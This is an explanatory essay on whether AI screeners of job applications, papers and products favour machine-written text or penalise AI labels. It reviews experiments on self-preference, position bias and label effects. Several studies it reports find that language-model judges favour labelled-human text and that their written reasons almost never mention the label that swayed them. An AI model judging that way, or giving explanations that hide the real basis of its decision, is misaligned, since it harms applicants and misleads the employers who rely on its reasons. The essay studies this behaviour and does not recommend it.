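# Should AI screeners ignore whether a text was written by a machine?

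## What would it mean for an AI screener to ignore who wrote a text?

AI systems now sort job applications, research papers, bids for contracts and product listings, and people write many of those texts with AI. Suppose Ruth and Tom, whose records are about equally good, apply for the same sales job. Ruth writes her CV unaided. Tom asks a chatbot to make his tighter and more professional, and sends the result. The employer's own AI system compares the two and puts Tom ahead. Tom's CV may simply be clearer, or the system may favour the kind of prose that AI produces, which has little to do with how well someone sells. If Tom had ticked a box on the form to say that AI helped him, the same system might have put Ruth ahead.

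The employer's system is an *AI screener*, meaning an AI system that scores, ranks, filters or chooses among submissions, whether it decides alone or advises a human who decides. The definition covers both arrangements because employers do not always know which one they have. *Recruitment rewired*, a report by Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, draws on talks with more than 30 employers. Most of them thought their tools only supported human decisions, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), but the regulator found that in practice the tools were making decisions without meaningful human involvement.

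A text's *provenance* is whether a person, a machine or both wrote it, and which machine. A judgement is *provenance-blind* if it would stay the same when only the text's provenance, its label or its machine-like style changed. A provenance-blind screener would give Tom the same rank whether the box was ticked or empty, and whether his facts were in his own words or the chatbot's.

### How a language model judges a text

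The screeners discussed here are mostly language models. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage, and it writes by making that prediction over and over. Further training makes it follow instructions, and the same program can then draft a CV or assess one. To use it as a judge, the employer writes a prompt that sets out the criteria, adds the CV and asks for a verdict. The verdict is also predicted text, perhaps a "7" or a "B". Anything in the prompt can influence it, including the CV's phrasing and any note about AI help as well as the candidate's sales record.

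Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (an LLM is a large language model). In its two main forms, the model either chooses between two texts or scores a single text. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had a model choose the stronger of two summaries of the same candidate. They shuffled the order because models sometimes favour whichever text comes first or second. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of texts. Comparing every pair among 141 applications would take 9,870 comparisons, while scoring each application would take 141 scores.

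Scores are easier to collect, but a model's scores can be higher than human reviewers' and can rank texts differently. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, had three models review 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Human reviewers had given the papers 4.3 on average. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave them 6.8, and the two open-weight models, Llama 4 and Qwen3, each gave 7.9. GPT-5 still ranked the papers roughly as the human reviewers had (a correlation of 0.62). Llama 4's scores bore no relation to the human ones and were as high for rejected papers as for accepted ones.

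Which of these faults matters depends on how the employer uses the scores. If every CV above a pass mark goes through, inflated scores let too many through. If the top ten go through, only the ranking matters, so raising every score by the same amount does no harm. A bonus for machine-like prose raises some scores more than others, so it can do harm under both rules, by lifting an applicant over the pass mark or past a rival.

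### How common AI is on both sides

Job applicants have adopted AI quickly. A survey by the British job board CharityJob, *AI in Job Applications 2026* (2026), found that 64% of candidates had used it for some part of an application, up from 46% a year before. *Students use AI to compete, yet oppose AI assessment* (Rea, 2026) reports that, among 5,000 students and graduates, 73% had used AI at some point in the process and 46% had used it to write a CV or cover letter. Because the share depends on which uses are counted, figures from surveys that asked different questions may not be comparable.

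Employers appear to use AI in hiring less than applicants think. SHRM, the American association for human-resources staff, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 and found that 27% of organisations used AI in recruiting. Some of that use is scheduling interviews and placing job adverts, so the share using AI to judge CVs is presumably smaller. Yet 95% of the students and graduates in Rea's survey believed that employers use AI to shortlist applicants, while Rea describes actual use in hiring as minimal. Respondents who thought employers always used AI were much more likely to use it themselves.

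It is therefore hard to say how many CVs like Tom's currently go through a screener like the one in the example. The surveys rely on employers' own reports, and the British regulator's findings suggest that some employers misdescribe what their tools do. AI use in peer review is better documented in at least one case. Every paper submitted to the main track of AAAI 2026, a large AI conference, received one clearly marked AI review. Fichtl and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey in which 53% of reviewers said they use AI when reviewing.

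### Labels, detectors and style

A screener has no direct access to provenance. It has only traces, and these arrive by three routes.

One is a label, a statement about who wrote the text. Tom's tick-box is a label, and because Tom made it himself, it is also a *disclosure*. A disclosure can be false or missing, and applicants who expect a penalty have a reason to leave it out.

Another is the output of a *detector*, software that guesses from a text's prose whether a machine wrote it. Detectors make mistakes, but the screener receives their guesses in much the same form as a label ("probably AI-generated"), so Ruth could be flagged even if she never used a chatbot.

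The remaining way a screener can get information about who wrote a text is through its style. Style is part of the text, so it reaches the screener even if nobody declares or estimates who the author is.

These routes give rise to two effects, and keeping them apart matters for almost everything else about the subject. Write *J*(*c*, *s*, *l*) for the judgement a screener gives to a submission with substance *c*, style *s* and label *l*. Then:

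- The *label effect* is *J*(*c*, *s*, machine) − *J*(*c*, *s*, human). The text is the same and only the statement about its author changes. A detector's flag counts as such a statement.
- The *style effect* is *J*(*c*, machine-like, *l*) − *J*(*c*, human-like, *l*). The substance and the label are the same and only the wording changes.

A provenance-blind screener has a label effect and a style effect of zero, whatever the text's substance. In other screeners, the two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a screener adds 0.5 points for machine-like prose and subtracts 0.8 for an AI label. An applicant who uses AI without disclosing it gains 0.5 points, while one who discloses it loses 0.3. If half of AI users disclose, AI users as a group score 0.1 points higher on average than everyone else, and an auditor who looked only at that average might well conclude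 that AI use hardly affects the screener's scores.

If the employer deletes the tick-box answers before the CVs reach the model, the label effect disappears but the style effect remains. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes a similar problem with gender. Researchers had six language models generate 35,280 CVs across 98 occupations, with the candidate's gender assigned at random in the prompts. After they removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the assigned gender 81% of the time from the remaining wording. That figure comes from experimental texts, so it does not show how well an employer could guess from real CVs, but it does show that deleting a fact can leave plenty of evidence for it. Xu and colleagues' experiment provides more direct evidence about provenance, because the models saw no label and most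 still favoured their own prose over a person's.

Removing information is therefore not enough to make a screener blind, and it isn't necessary either. A screener could have Tom's disclosure in its prompt and still give the score it would have given without it. An employer might want this if a recruiter needs the disclosure later for another purpose.

The style effect is hard to define because style and substance can't always be separated cleanly. If the chatbot moved Tom's best sales figures to the top, a screener that rewards clarity would rank him higher, as it would if a friend had made the same edit. Xu and colleagues count clarity, coherence, fluency and organisation as quality, and they try to hold quality constant before they call any remaining preference a bias. That seems right for a sales job, but how much of a text counts as mere style depends on what the text is meant to demonstrate.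 For a job writing advertisements, the prose is a sample of the work, and the employer may care a good deal about who wrote it.

### Eligibility, triage and merit

Whether a person or a machine wrote a text can matter at three stages of screening: *eligibility* (whether the submission is allowed), *triage* (how closely a person or program examines it), and *merit* (the score it gets). A rule can ignore authorship at one stage but not another, so an employer's statement that "our system ignores AI use" is incomplete unless it specifies the stages.

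Some employers would use provenance to decide eligibility. In a TopResume survey of 600 American hiring managers, reported by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, nearly 20% said they would reject a candidate over an AI-generated CV or cover letter. Under that rule, Tom would be rejected before anyone considered his sales record. A different employer might accept all CVs and score them the same way, but have a recruiter call the previous employers of anyone who disclosed AI help, in case a chatbot embellished the CV. Tom would be eligible there and his score would be unaffected, but he would get a closer check than Ruth. That employer ignores provenance when judging eligibility and merit, but not in triage.

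A ban on AI-written text can also work badly when the screening model favours machine-like prose. Suppose an employer forbids AI-written CVs, relies on applicants to disclose AI use, and scores the remaining CVs with such a model. Applicants who admit using AI are excluded, while those who kept quiet about it stay in the pool, and the model gives them an advantage over Ruth, who followed the rule.

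The early stages matter a lot because employers receive so many applications. British employers received 141 for each graduate role in the latest Institute of Student Employers survey (ISE, 2026), so a CV that triage ranks at the bottom may never receive a careful score. Xu and colleagues point out that, in early screening generally, a qualified candidate who is wrongly dropped does not come back, while an unqualified one who is wrongly passed can still fail at interview.

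Employers also vary the rule by task, so the same firm can ignore whether a machine wrote a CV but treat machine writing in a timed test as grounds for suspicion. In ISE figures for 2025, about half of employers had no problem with candidates using AI, though largely for cover letters, CVs and online application forms. In the 2026 survey, the most common kind of misconduct employers reported was unauthorised AI use in interviews and online assessments. That survey also found that 82% of employers were giving candidates guidance on what they may do, up from 55%.

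### Which machine, and how much of it

Suppose Ruth gives in and uses a chatbot too, and hers runs on the same model as the employer's screener while Tom's does not. Both would tick the same box. Ruth could still have an advantage because of what researchers call *self-preference*, a model's tendency to favour its own text over equally good text from people or other models.

Xu and colleagues measured the two comparisons separately. Models strongly and fairly consistently preferred their own writing to human writing, but their preference for it over other models' writing was inconsistent. A screener could therefore pass a test for one bias and fail a test for the other. An employer's promise to treat human and machine writing alike doesn't cover the choice between two chatbots' writing, and applicants usually can't tell which model is screening them.

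The amount of machine writing also varies, but a single tick-box for "AI used" puts everyone who used it in one category. One applicant asks for a spelling check, while another has the chatbot produce the whole document from a job title and a few dates. Tom's request for a tighter version falls somewhere in between. Novoresume's *42% of Americans Used AI on Their Last Resume* (2026) reports that, of 2,000 American adults, 42.6% used AI the last time they updated a CV, but only 7.5% let it write most or all of the document. Novoresume sells a CV builder and published the figures in a press release, so they deserve some caution, but it is plausible that many people use AI to polish a CV and few have it write the whole thing.

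Experiments also have to pick a point on this range. In Xu and colleagues' study, the researchers deleted each applicant's summary, had a model write a new one from the rest of the CV, and left the other sections alone, which amounts to full generation of one paragraph. Tom had a chatbot go over his own draft, so more of his wording probably survived, and the style effect on his CV could well be smaller than the one the researchers measured.

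## Do AI screeners favour machine-written text, and why?

Most models that researchers have tested favour machine-written text, often by a wide margin. It is harder to tell how much of that margin is bias, because machine-written text is sometimes better. The two experiments most directly relevant to Ruth and Tom used models from 2024 or earlier.

### Products, paper abstracts and films

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected human-written descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and three models that anyone can download (Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5) each write a rival description of every item. The same five models then acted as judges. A judge saw the human description and a machine description of the same item, and had to recommend a product, pick a paper for a literature review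 or choose a film to buy.

The researchers tried to give the writing model the same facts that the human writer had. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features, and the writing model worked from the title and that list. For papers, the model received the full text without the abstract. The researchers also set a word limit, because the model's abstracts otherwise ran two to three times as long as the human ones. Films were less tightly controlled, because the model received only a title and a year and had to rely on its training for the plot. The two summaries of a film could therefore differ in content as well as wording.

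The judges might prefer the machine text because it is better, not because they are biased. So Laurito and colleagues also asked 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, to choose between the descriptions without knowing who had written them. The team measured bias as how much more often the models chose machine text than the assistants did. The assistants judged only the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

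| Item | Machine text by | Humans chose machine text | Models chose machine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap between human and model preferences is largest for products, where people mostly preferred the human-written advertisement while the models overwhelmingly preferred GPT-4's. The gap is much smaller for abstracts and films, and there is none for GPT-3.5's film summaries. The human baseline is weak because only six people judged each kind of item, they were not spending their own money, and they could answer that they had no preference. Laurito and colleagues call this part of the study preliminary.

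### How a habit of picking the first item hides a preference

Laurito and colleagues showed every pair of texts twice, once in each order, so a model's habit of picking whichever text comes first could not favour either the human or the machine. That habit could still make a preference look weaker than it is. Suppose a model picks the first text regardless of content in 80% of cases, and in the other 20% picks the machine text nine times out of ten. Over the two orders, the 80% splits evenly between human and machine, so the machine text wins 40% + 18% = 58% of the time overall, even though the model picks it 90% of the time when content decides.

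Some of the models strongly favoured whichever option came first. In tests that used GPT-4's descriptions, GPT-4 picked the first film in 73% of comparisons, and Llama 3.1 picked the first product equally often. Żatuchin (2026) re-examined the study's public records in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. In the 27 runs that logged the position of the chosen text, order decided the choice for a median of 40% of the items.

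Llama 3.1 appeared to favour its own product descriptions about 20 percentage points less than the other models favoured them. But the order in which the texts were shown decided 72% of Llama's choices about those descriptions and only 26% of the other models' choices. Among items where a model chose the same text in both orders, the difference almost disappeared. The percentages for models in the table above are therefore more likely to understate their preference than to exaggerate it.

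### Why the product result looked like bias and the abstract result did not

In *AI AI Bias*, the 2024 preprint of the same study, Laurito, Davis and colleagues covered only products and paper abstracts. They called the product result a clear case of implicit discrimination and the abstract result inconclusive.

The researchers reasoned that the judge was choosing a product, and both descriptions were of the same product, so nicer prose could not indicate a better purchase. The human raters' choices supported this, since they saw nothing in GPT-4's advertisements that made the products more attractive. The researchers allowed that models might be better shoppers than people and notice something the raters missed, but thought it more likely that the prose itself had swayed the models.

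Both parts of the argument are weaker for abstracts. The raters also tended to prefer GPT-4's abstracts, so GPT-4 may just write better ones. And an abstract is a sample of the paper's writing, so a judge has some reason to consider its style.

The published article drops this distinction and claims a bias on average across all three kinds of item. The earlier caution still seems right for abstracts. Models chose GPT-4's abstracts 17 points more often than people did, but only six people rated them, and a different six might have narrowed or closed the gap.

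Yu (2025) criticised the article in a letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, suggesting that the models may be reacting to surface patterns of style without recognising an AI author, and that human texts, especially amateur ones, may be less polished. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that much of the human text was expert work, because online sellers often hire professional writers and researchers work hard on their abstracts.

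They conceded more about style, accepting that the result could be a "halo effect", in which AI-sounding prose makes a model rate the thing described more highly. They still regard that as a fault, because the style of an advertisement is poor evidence about the product. A screener that marks down someone like Ruth for her style does her the same harm whether or not it has identified her as human.

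### The experiment with 2,245 CVs

Xu and colleagues studied this question in hiring, using 2,245 CVs that job seekers had posted on the site LiveCareer before generative AI was in wide use. Seven main models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4-turbo, Llama 3.3, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3) wrote replacement summaries of 30 to 80 words. The study also included two very small Llama models to test whether size matters. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and had to answer "A" or "B".

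The researchers measured the preference with two formulas from research on algorithmic fairness. *S* is 1 for a text that the judging model wrote and 0 for the competing text, and *Y′* is 1 if the model picks the text.

*Statistical parity* holds when a judge picks texts from both sources at the same rate. The bias is the distance from that:

P(*Y′* = 1 | *S* = 1) − P(*Y′* = 1 | *S* = 0)

In a forced choice, a model that picks its own text with probability *p* picks the rival text with probability 1 − *p*, so the bias is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. A bias of zero means the model picks its own text half the time. A bias of 82% means it picks its own text 91% of the time, because 2 × 0.91 − 1 = 0.82.

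Xu and colleagues describe a figure like this as the model being that much "more likely" to select its own text, which is easy to misread. A model that picks its own text 91 times in 100 is about ten times as likely to pick it as the rival text. Eight of the nine models favoured themselves, with biases from 26% to 98%, which means they picked their own summary between 63% and 99% of the time.

Statistical parity takes no account of which summary is better. *Equal opportunity* does. Let *Y* = 1 if a human evaluator would judge the text the better of the two. The bias is then:

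P(*Y′* = 1 | *S* = 1, *Y* = 1) − P(*Y′* = 1 | *S* = 0, *Y* = 1)

The bias score is how often the model picks its own text when that text is better, minus how often it picks the rival text when the rival is better. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had already applied this formula to chatbot answers. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 also picked it in 1,852 of 1,960 pairs (94.5%). When people preferred the other chatbot's answer, GPT-4 picked that answer in only 118 of 278 pairs (42.5%). The bias is therefore 52 percentage points.

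Even with this formula, something else can look like self-preference. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of those pairs, so a judge that didn't favour its own writing but leaned towards the usual winner when unsure would also have agreed with people more often when GPT-4 won.

Since *Y* is hard to observe, Xu and colleagues estimated equal opportunity in two ways. One was a regression that compared the two summaries in each pair, holding constant features that might reflect quality, including length, long words, emotional tone, pronouns and the overlap between the summary and the rest of the CV. After these adjustments, GPT-4o had a bias of 82%, Llama 3.3 79% and DeepSeek-V3 72%. Six of the seven main models fell between 67% and 82%, while Mistral, the smallest of the seven, had 28%. The smaller of the two tiny Llama models showed no preference for its own summaries. These figures come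 from the June 2026 version of the paper. Their October 2025 conference abstract gave a range of 68% to 92%, so older accounts may contain higher figures.

The other estimate used 18 paid annotators, who compared summaries without knowing where they came from. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 consistently chose their own summary over the human one, even where the annotators thought the human one was better. This is more persuasive than the regression, because counts of pronouns and long words are a poor measure of a summary's quality. But the sample was small, with three annotators per comparison and 30 pairs each. A comparison of Llama 3.3's summaries with GPT-4o's by the same method gave a bias of 13 points, with a margin of error from −22 to 47.

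Finally, the researchers simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, a model was given two summaries for each of five candidates, one written by a person and one by the model itself, and chose four of the ten. An unbiased model would choose two of each kind on average. Depending on the occupation, candidates with the model's own summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields like agriculture and the car trade.

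### What the CV figures leave out

A forced choice measures how consistently a judge prefers one side, not how strongly. Suppose a judge gives every machine summary a tenth of a point more than its human rival. With no ties allowed, it would pick the machine summary every time and score a bias of 100%, yet a slightly better sales record would be enough to put Ruth ahead. Laurito and colleagues' experiments have the same limitation. Both studies hold the substance fixed and ask the model to break what ought to be a tie. Neither measures how much better Ruth's record would have to be to make up for her prose.

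The main CV comparison has a more serious problem. The model wrote its summary after reading the whole CV, but the judge saw only the two summaries. In one example from the paper's appendix, the applicant's own summary mentions a friendly attitude, network issues and customer support. GPT-4o's version lists two languages, Microsoft Office, a named degree and university, and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. The judge's task was to choose the stronger candidate on "relevance, skills, and experience". A sensible human recruiter who saw only those two summaries might well choose GPT-4o's, because it contains more skills and experience.

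A real screener would usually have the rest of the CV, including the same degree and jobs, so much of that advantage would disappear. The regression includes the overlap between summary and CV, which should correct for part of the problem, but probably not all of it.

Xu and colleagues also ran a version that avoids most of it. They gave each model the human summary and told it to improve the wording without adding or removing anything, which is close to what Tom did. GPT-4o's adjusted bias fell from 82% to about 49%, going by the regression coefficients. It picked its own revision about 74% of the time instead of 91%. The adjusted bias fell less for Llama 3.3, from 79% to about 69%, and for DeepSeek-V3, from 72% to about 64%.

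That is the better guide to Tom's case, and it is still a large preference. Some of it may be deserved, since the models were told to make the text clearer and may have done so. The simulation doesn't settle whether it is deserved either, because it used summaries written from the whole CV and gave the screener no description of "the role" it was choosing the best candidates for.

### Does a model recognise its own writing?

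The reason a screener prefers Tom's CV matters to Ruth. If the screener favours prose it recognises as its own, Tom gains only when his chatbot runs on the same model as the screener. If it favours any familiar prose, almost any chatbot will help him. If the chatbot simply writes better than Ruth does, he may deserve part of his lead.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models recognise and prefer their own summaries of news articles. They showed pairs of summaries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, with one summary in each pair written by the model itself. Some prompts asked the model which summary was better, and others asked which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

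The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples to recognise their own summaries, which raised both models' accuracy above 90%. The models' preference for their own text increased roughly linearly with their accuracy at recognising it. Models the researchers had trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, fell on the same line.

This is suggestive, but Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. A model sensitive to familiar phrasing might do better at both tasks. Recognition also got worse when the models saw one summary at a time, as a screener that scores CVs individually would. GPT-4 could still tell authors apart to some extent, but it hardly ever identified a text as its own, even when it was.

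The recognition explanation has a bigger problem with the results on products, papers and films. If each model favoured its own prose because it recognised it, each should favour its own descriptions more than the other models do. Żatuchin could check this because the five models that wrote Laurito and colleagues' descriptions also judged them. Some models' writing appeals to every judge, and some judges favour machine text whichever model wrote it. Żatuchin adjusted for both effects, then measured any preference that remained when a model judged its own work.

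Very little of the models' preference for machine-written text was a preference for their own. Across 21,828 valid choices, the extra preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, and chance would produce at least that much about one time in seven. The data would almost certainly have revealed an extra preference of five points, but they can't show whether there was one of two or three. By comparison, models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 41 and 59 points more often than people did. All five models favoured these descriptions, and whether the judge was GPT-4 made hardly any difference.

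Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares that the question is relevant to its business. The calculation uses public data that anyone can check.

Self-recognition also explains the CV experiment's results poorly. After adjustment for quality, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's (a bias of 12%) and Llama 3.3's (15.5%). But GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own, so even if it can recognise its own writing, it didn't prefer it. Recognition may well contribute to the bias in particular models, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason that machine text beats human text.

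### Familiar text

Wataoka and colleagues proposed that models favour text they find easy to predict. The usual measure of this is *perplexity*, which combines the probabilities that the model gives to each word after those before it (strictly, to each token, which is a word or a piece of one). For a text of *N* words, perplexity is

exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ log P(*wᵢ* | *w*₁, …, *wᵢ*₋₁) )

where the sum runs over every word *wᵢ*. If the model gave each word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. If it gave each word one in two, the perplexity would be 2. Low perplexity means that the text holds few surprises for that model. Models tend to find their own output unsurprising, because they produced it by choosing words they considered likely.

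The researchers took pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared, and calculated how predictable each answer was to the model judging it. Most of the six models in this part of the study tended to choose the more predictable answer. People did too, to some extent, but four of the models did so more strongly. The researchers then separated the pairs that contained the judge's own answer from those that didn't. For most models the pattern was the same in both groups, so knowing that the judge had written an answer added little to knowing how predictable it was.

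This explanation fits the shared preference that Żatuchin found. Different companies train their models on overlapping collections of text and refine them in similar ways, so one model's prose is probably fairly predictable to another. It would also explain why a model could favour machine text without identifying its author.

The evidence has two gaps. Wataoka and colleagues could not test the explanation on GPT-4, the model with the strongest self-preference in their study, because they could not obtain its perplexities. They later added Llama 2 and Llama 3, which showed the same pattern. The second gap is that they compared existing answers, and a predictable answer may differ from a surprising one in other ways, such as being clearer or staying closer to the question.

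*Beyond the Surface* (2025) examines text style as one influence on self-preference. Żatuchin reports that when the researchers changed only the style, rewriting both answers in a single one, self-preference fell by a third to a half. Style therefore accounts for a good part of the effect, but not all of it.

### When the preference is deserved

Maths and programming problems have right answers, so we can check whether a model that favours its own answer is correct to do so. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on maths problems, factual questions and coding tasks. They looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

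The stronger models favoured their own answers more, and mostly with good reason. When the largest version of Qwen2.5 chose its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because such cases were rare.

The 86% could come from self-preference or from the judge repeating its original mistake. When a model gets a problem wrong, the error that produced its answer will usually also lead it to judge that answer correct. To separate the two explanations, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took the questions a judge had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer. The questions were still ones the judge couldn't answer correctly, but it no longer had an answer of its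 own to favour. They counted as self-preference only the extra votes that the judge's own wrong answer received compared with the substitute.

They applied this test to four earlier studies, using 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference those studies had measured, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. Some judges favoured other models' wrong answers over their own, while others still showed a real preference for themselves. On one test of general helpfulness, a version of Google's Gemma 2 had chosen its own inferior answer 43.5% of the time, and uncertainty did not explain 22.9 percentage points of that.

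This is good reason to distrust a large self-preference figure from any study that lacks such a control. It is less relevant to Ruth and Tom, because Roytburg and colleagues tested whether a judge favours its own answers over other models' answers, while Ruth's problem is a judge that favours machine-written text over people's writing. If every model favours machine-written answers, replacing one model's answer with another's would leave that shared preference in the baseline, and the test would not detect it.

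CVs have no answer key either. The nearest equivalent would be how well each applicant later did the job, but neither Xu and colleagues nor Laurito and colleagues had that data, so they relied on human opinion and measurable features of the text. Human opinion is a reasonable standard for whether a summary is clear, but a weaker one for whether a screener has chosen the better salesperson, because smooth prose can also mislead human recruiters.

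### Do newer models behave the same way?

Recent results on self-preference are mixed. *UDA* (2025) compared how models rated their own answers with how other judges rated them, and found differences ranging from −38% to +90% on one benchmark. In a 2026 study included in Żatuchin's survey, Yang and colleagues gave 20 judges pairs of equal quality. Eight judges favoured themselves and nine marked themselves down. Guey and Bougault (2026) found no self-preference in four families of mid-range models on tasks where software could check the answers, although they could not rule out an effect smaller than 13 points.

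In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three models from late 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, score 90 texts from 0 to 10. Models from the same three companies had written the texts, and nothing indicated the author. Popov calculated an expected score for each text from how strict the judge was and how well the writer did with the other judges. Gemini scored its own family's writing 0.55 points above the expected score, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's 0.34 points above. Claude scored its own family's writing 0.28 points below.

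Half a point out of ten can matter because these models use only a small part of the scale. The models scored four documents that Popov had written, and GPT-6.1 Sol's scores all fell between 4.6 and 6.5. If an employer's screener bunches its scores like that, half a point could move an applicant past many rivals.

Popov's result means an employer can't assume that all models have the same preferences, or that a model will favour its own maker's prose, since Claude did the opposite. It doesn't contradict Żatuchin's result, because the studies used different models, and one used scores while the other used choices.

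Some evidence suggests that models still share many of their preferences. Żatuchin cites work by Wu and colleagues, who inferred rules for which web pages AI search engines prefer and found that Gemini, GPT and Claude shared about four-fifths of them. But those rules cover a good deal besides prose style, and Popov's 90 texts were all machine-written. Neither study shows whether a current model would still rank Tom's polished CV above the one Ruth wrote herself.

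## What happens when the text is labelled as machine-written?

Language models often mark a text down when it is labelled as machine-written, so if Tom ticks the box, he could lose what he gained from his chatbot's wording. The penalty varies widely. In some experiments the label lowers the score by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, and in others it reverses a third of the verdicts.

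### Queneau against GPT-4

In 1947 the French writer Raymond Queneau published *Exercises in Style*, which tells the same dull story about a man on a bus in 99 different ways. For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 of these exercises from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a science-fiction version and one in Cockney. They then had GPT-4 write its own version of each exercise, giving it Queneau's plainest telling of the story and a short instruction for the style.

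In the first study, 556 people and 13 language models chose which passage in each pair better matched the named style. One group saw the passages without author labels. A second group saw correct labels ("Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4"), and a third saw those labels swapped.

| Who chose GPT-4's passage | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
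|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

The label effect, which is the difference between the last two columns, is 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for models. Each of the 13 models showed a larger effect than people did on average. Without labels, the models split almost evenly between Queneau and GPT-4, so they showed no general preference for machine text here. Queneau writes better than most job applicants, though, so this result may not hold for CVs.

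Swapping the labels changes two things at once, because one passage loses the human label and the other gains it. The drop from no labels to correct labels is a closer guide to what Tom risks by ticking the box. That drop is about 20 points for models and 7.5 for people.

The effect doesn't depend on naming a famous author like Queneau. Haverals and Martin ran the models again with plainer labels ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored"), and once more with labels that favoured the AI ("written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human"). The effect was about as large both times.

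The label effect doesn't depend on GPT-4's writing either. In the second study, 14 models each wrote all 30 exercises, and each judged the work of all 14 against Queneau's. Over 17,596 judgements, they chose the machine passage 39.9% of the time with correct labels and 65.7% with swapped ones, a label effect of 25.8 points. The effect varied widely across combinations of judge and writer, from 70 points in favour of the human label to 6.7 points in favour of the AI label.

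These experiments ran in spring 2025, so the models are now old. The task also depends heavily on taste, which probably makes a label more influential than it would be for a sales record.

### What the models gave as their reasons

Each model in the second study judged the same two passages with correct labels and again with swapped labels, and wrote a short reason each time. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of 5,846 such comparisons. Some of those changes are noise, since models don't always give the same answer twice. But when a criterion in those reasons, such as vocabulary or fit with the genre, switched from supporting one passage to supporting the other, the switch favoured the passage labelled as human-written at least 85% of the time.

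In the Cockney exercise, models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 runs when it was correctly labelled and in 35 of 39 when it was labelled as human-written. They praised Wright's phonetic spelling as a serious attempt at the accent when the labels were correct, but one model called the same spelling "nearly incomprehensible" when the labels were swapped.

Judges can reasonably disagree about the Cockney exercise because there is no correct way to write Cockney, but the lipogram exercise has a clear rule, which bans the letter "e". Wright's text follows the rule, while GPT-4's breaks it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version in 23 of 36 runs when it carried the human label and in 11 of 38 when it carried the true one. One model wrote that the passage had successfully avoided the letter. People chose GPT-4's version less often under the human label, in 6 of 33 cases compared with 12 of 31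 under the true one. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a label can sway a model even on a rule it could check, at least if it is bad at checking, and language models of that period were notoriously poor at counting letters.

The effect of a label would not be obvious to an employer who read the reasons for a single decision. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. People had written all the texts, but the researchers labelled some as the work of a language model. Gemini picked the first story 83% of the time when the labels attributed it to a human and the second to a language model, and 61% of the time when the labels were swapped. For GPT-4o, the swap made a difference of 16 percentage points. For the answers to everyday questions, the differences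 were only 4 to 6 points, which could be chance with so few pairs.

The models' written reasons never mentioned the labels, citing clarity, fluency and completeness as strengths instead. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six models, found that reasons mentioned a label identifying the author as human or machine in at most 2% of cases. The models only had to explain briefly why one response was better, so the omission is not very surprising. But if Tom lost his place because of his tick-box, the screener's explanation would probably be about something else.

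### Why the penalty is sometimes tiny

Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Transparency?*, tested something closer to Tom's disclosure. For half of the readers, they added a line to a human-written news article saying that it "was created with assistance from Artificial Intelligence (AI) tools". They also varied the supposed author's race and gender through a photo and biography. The 1,970 participants rated the article's trustworthiness, writing and other qualities on seven-point scales. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, produced another 2,520 ratings.

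The line lowered ratings from people and models alike, but by less than 0.15 points. GPT-4o-mini took off 0.11 and Qwen 0.13.

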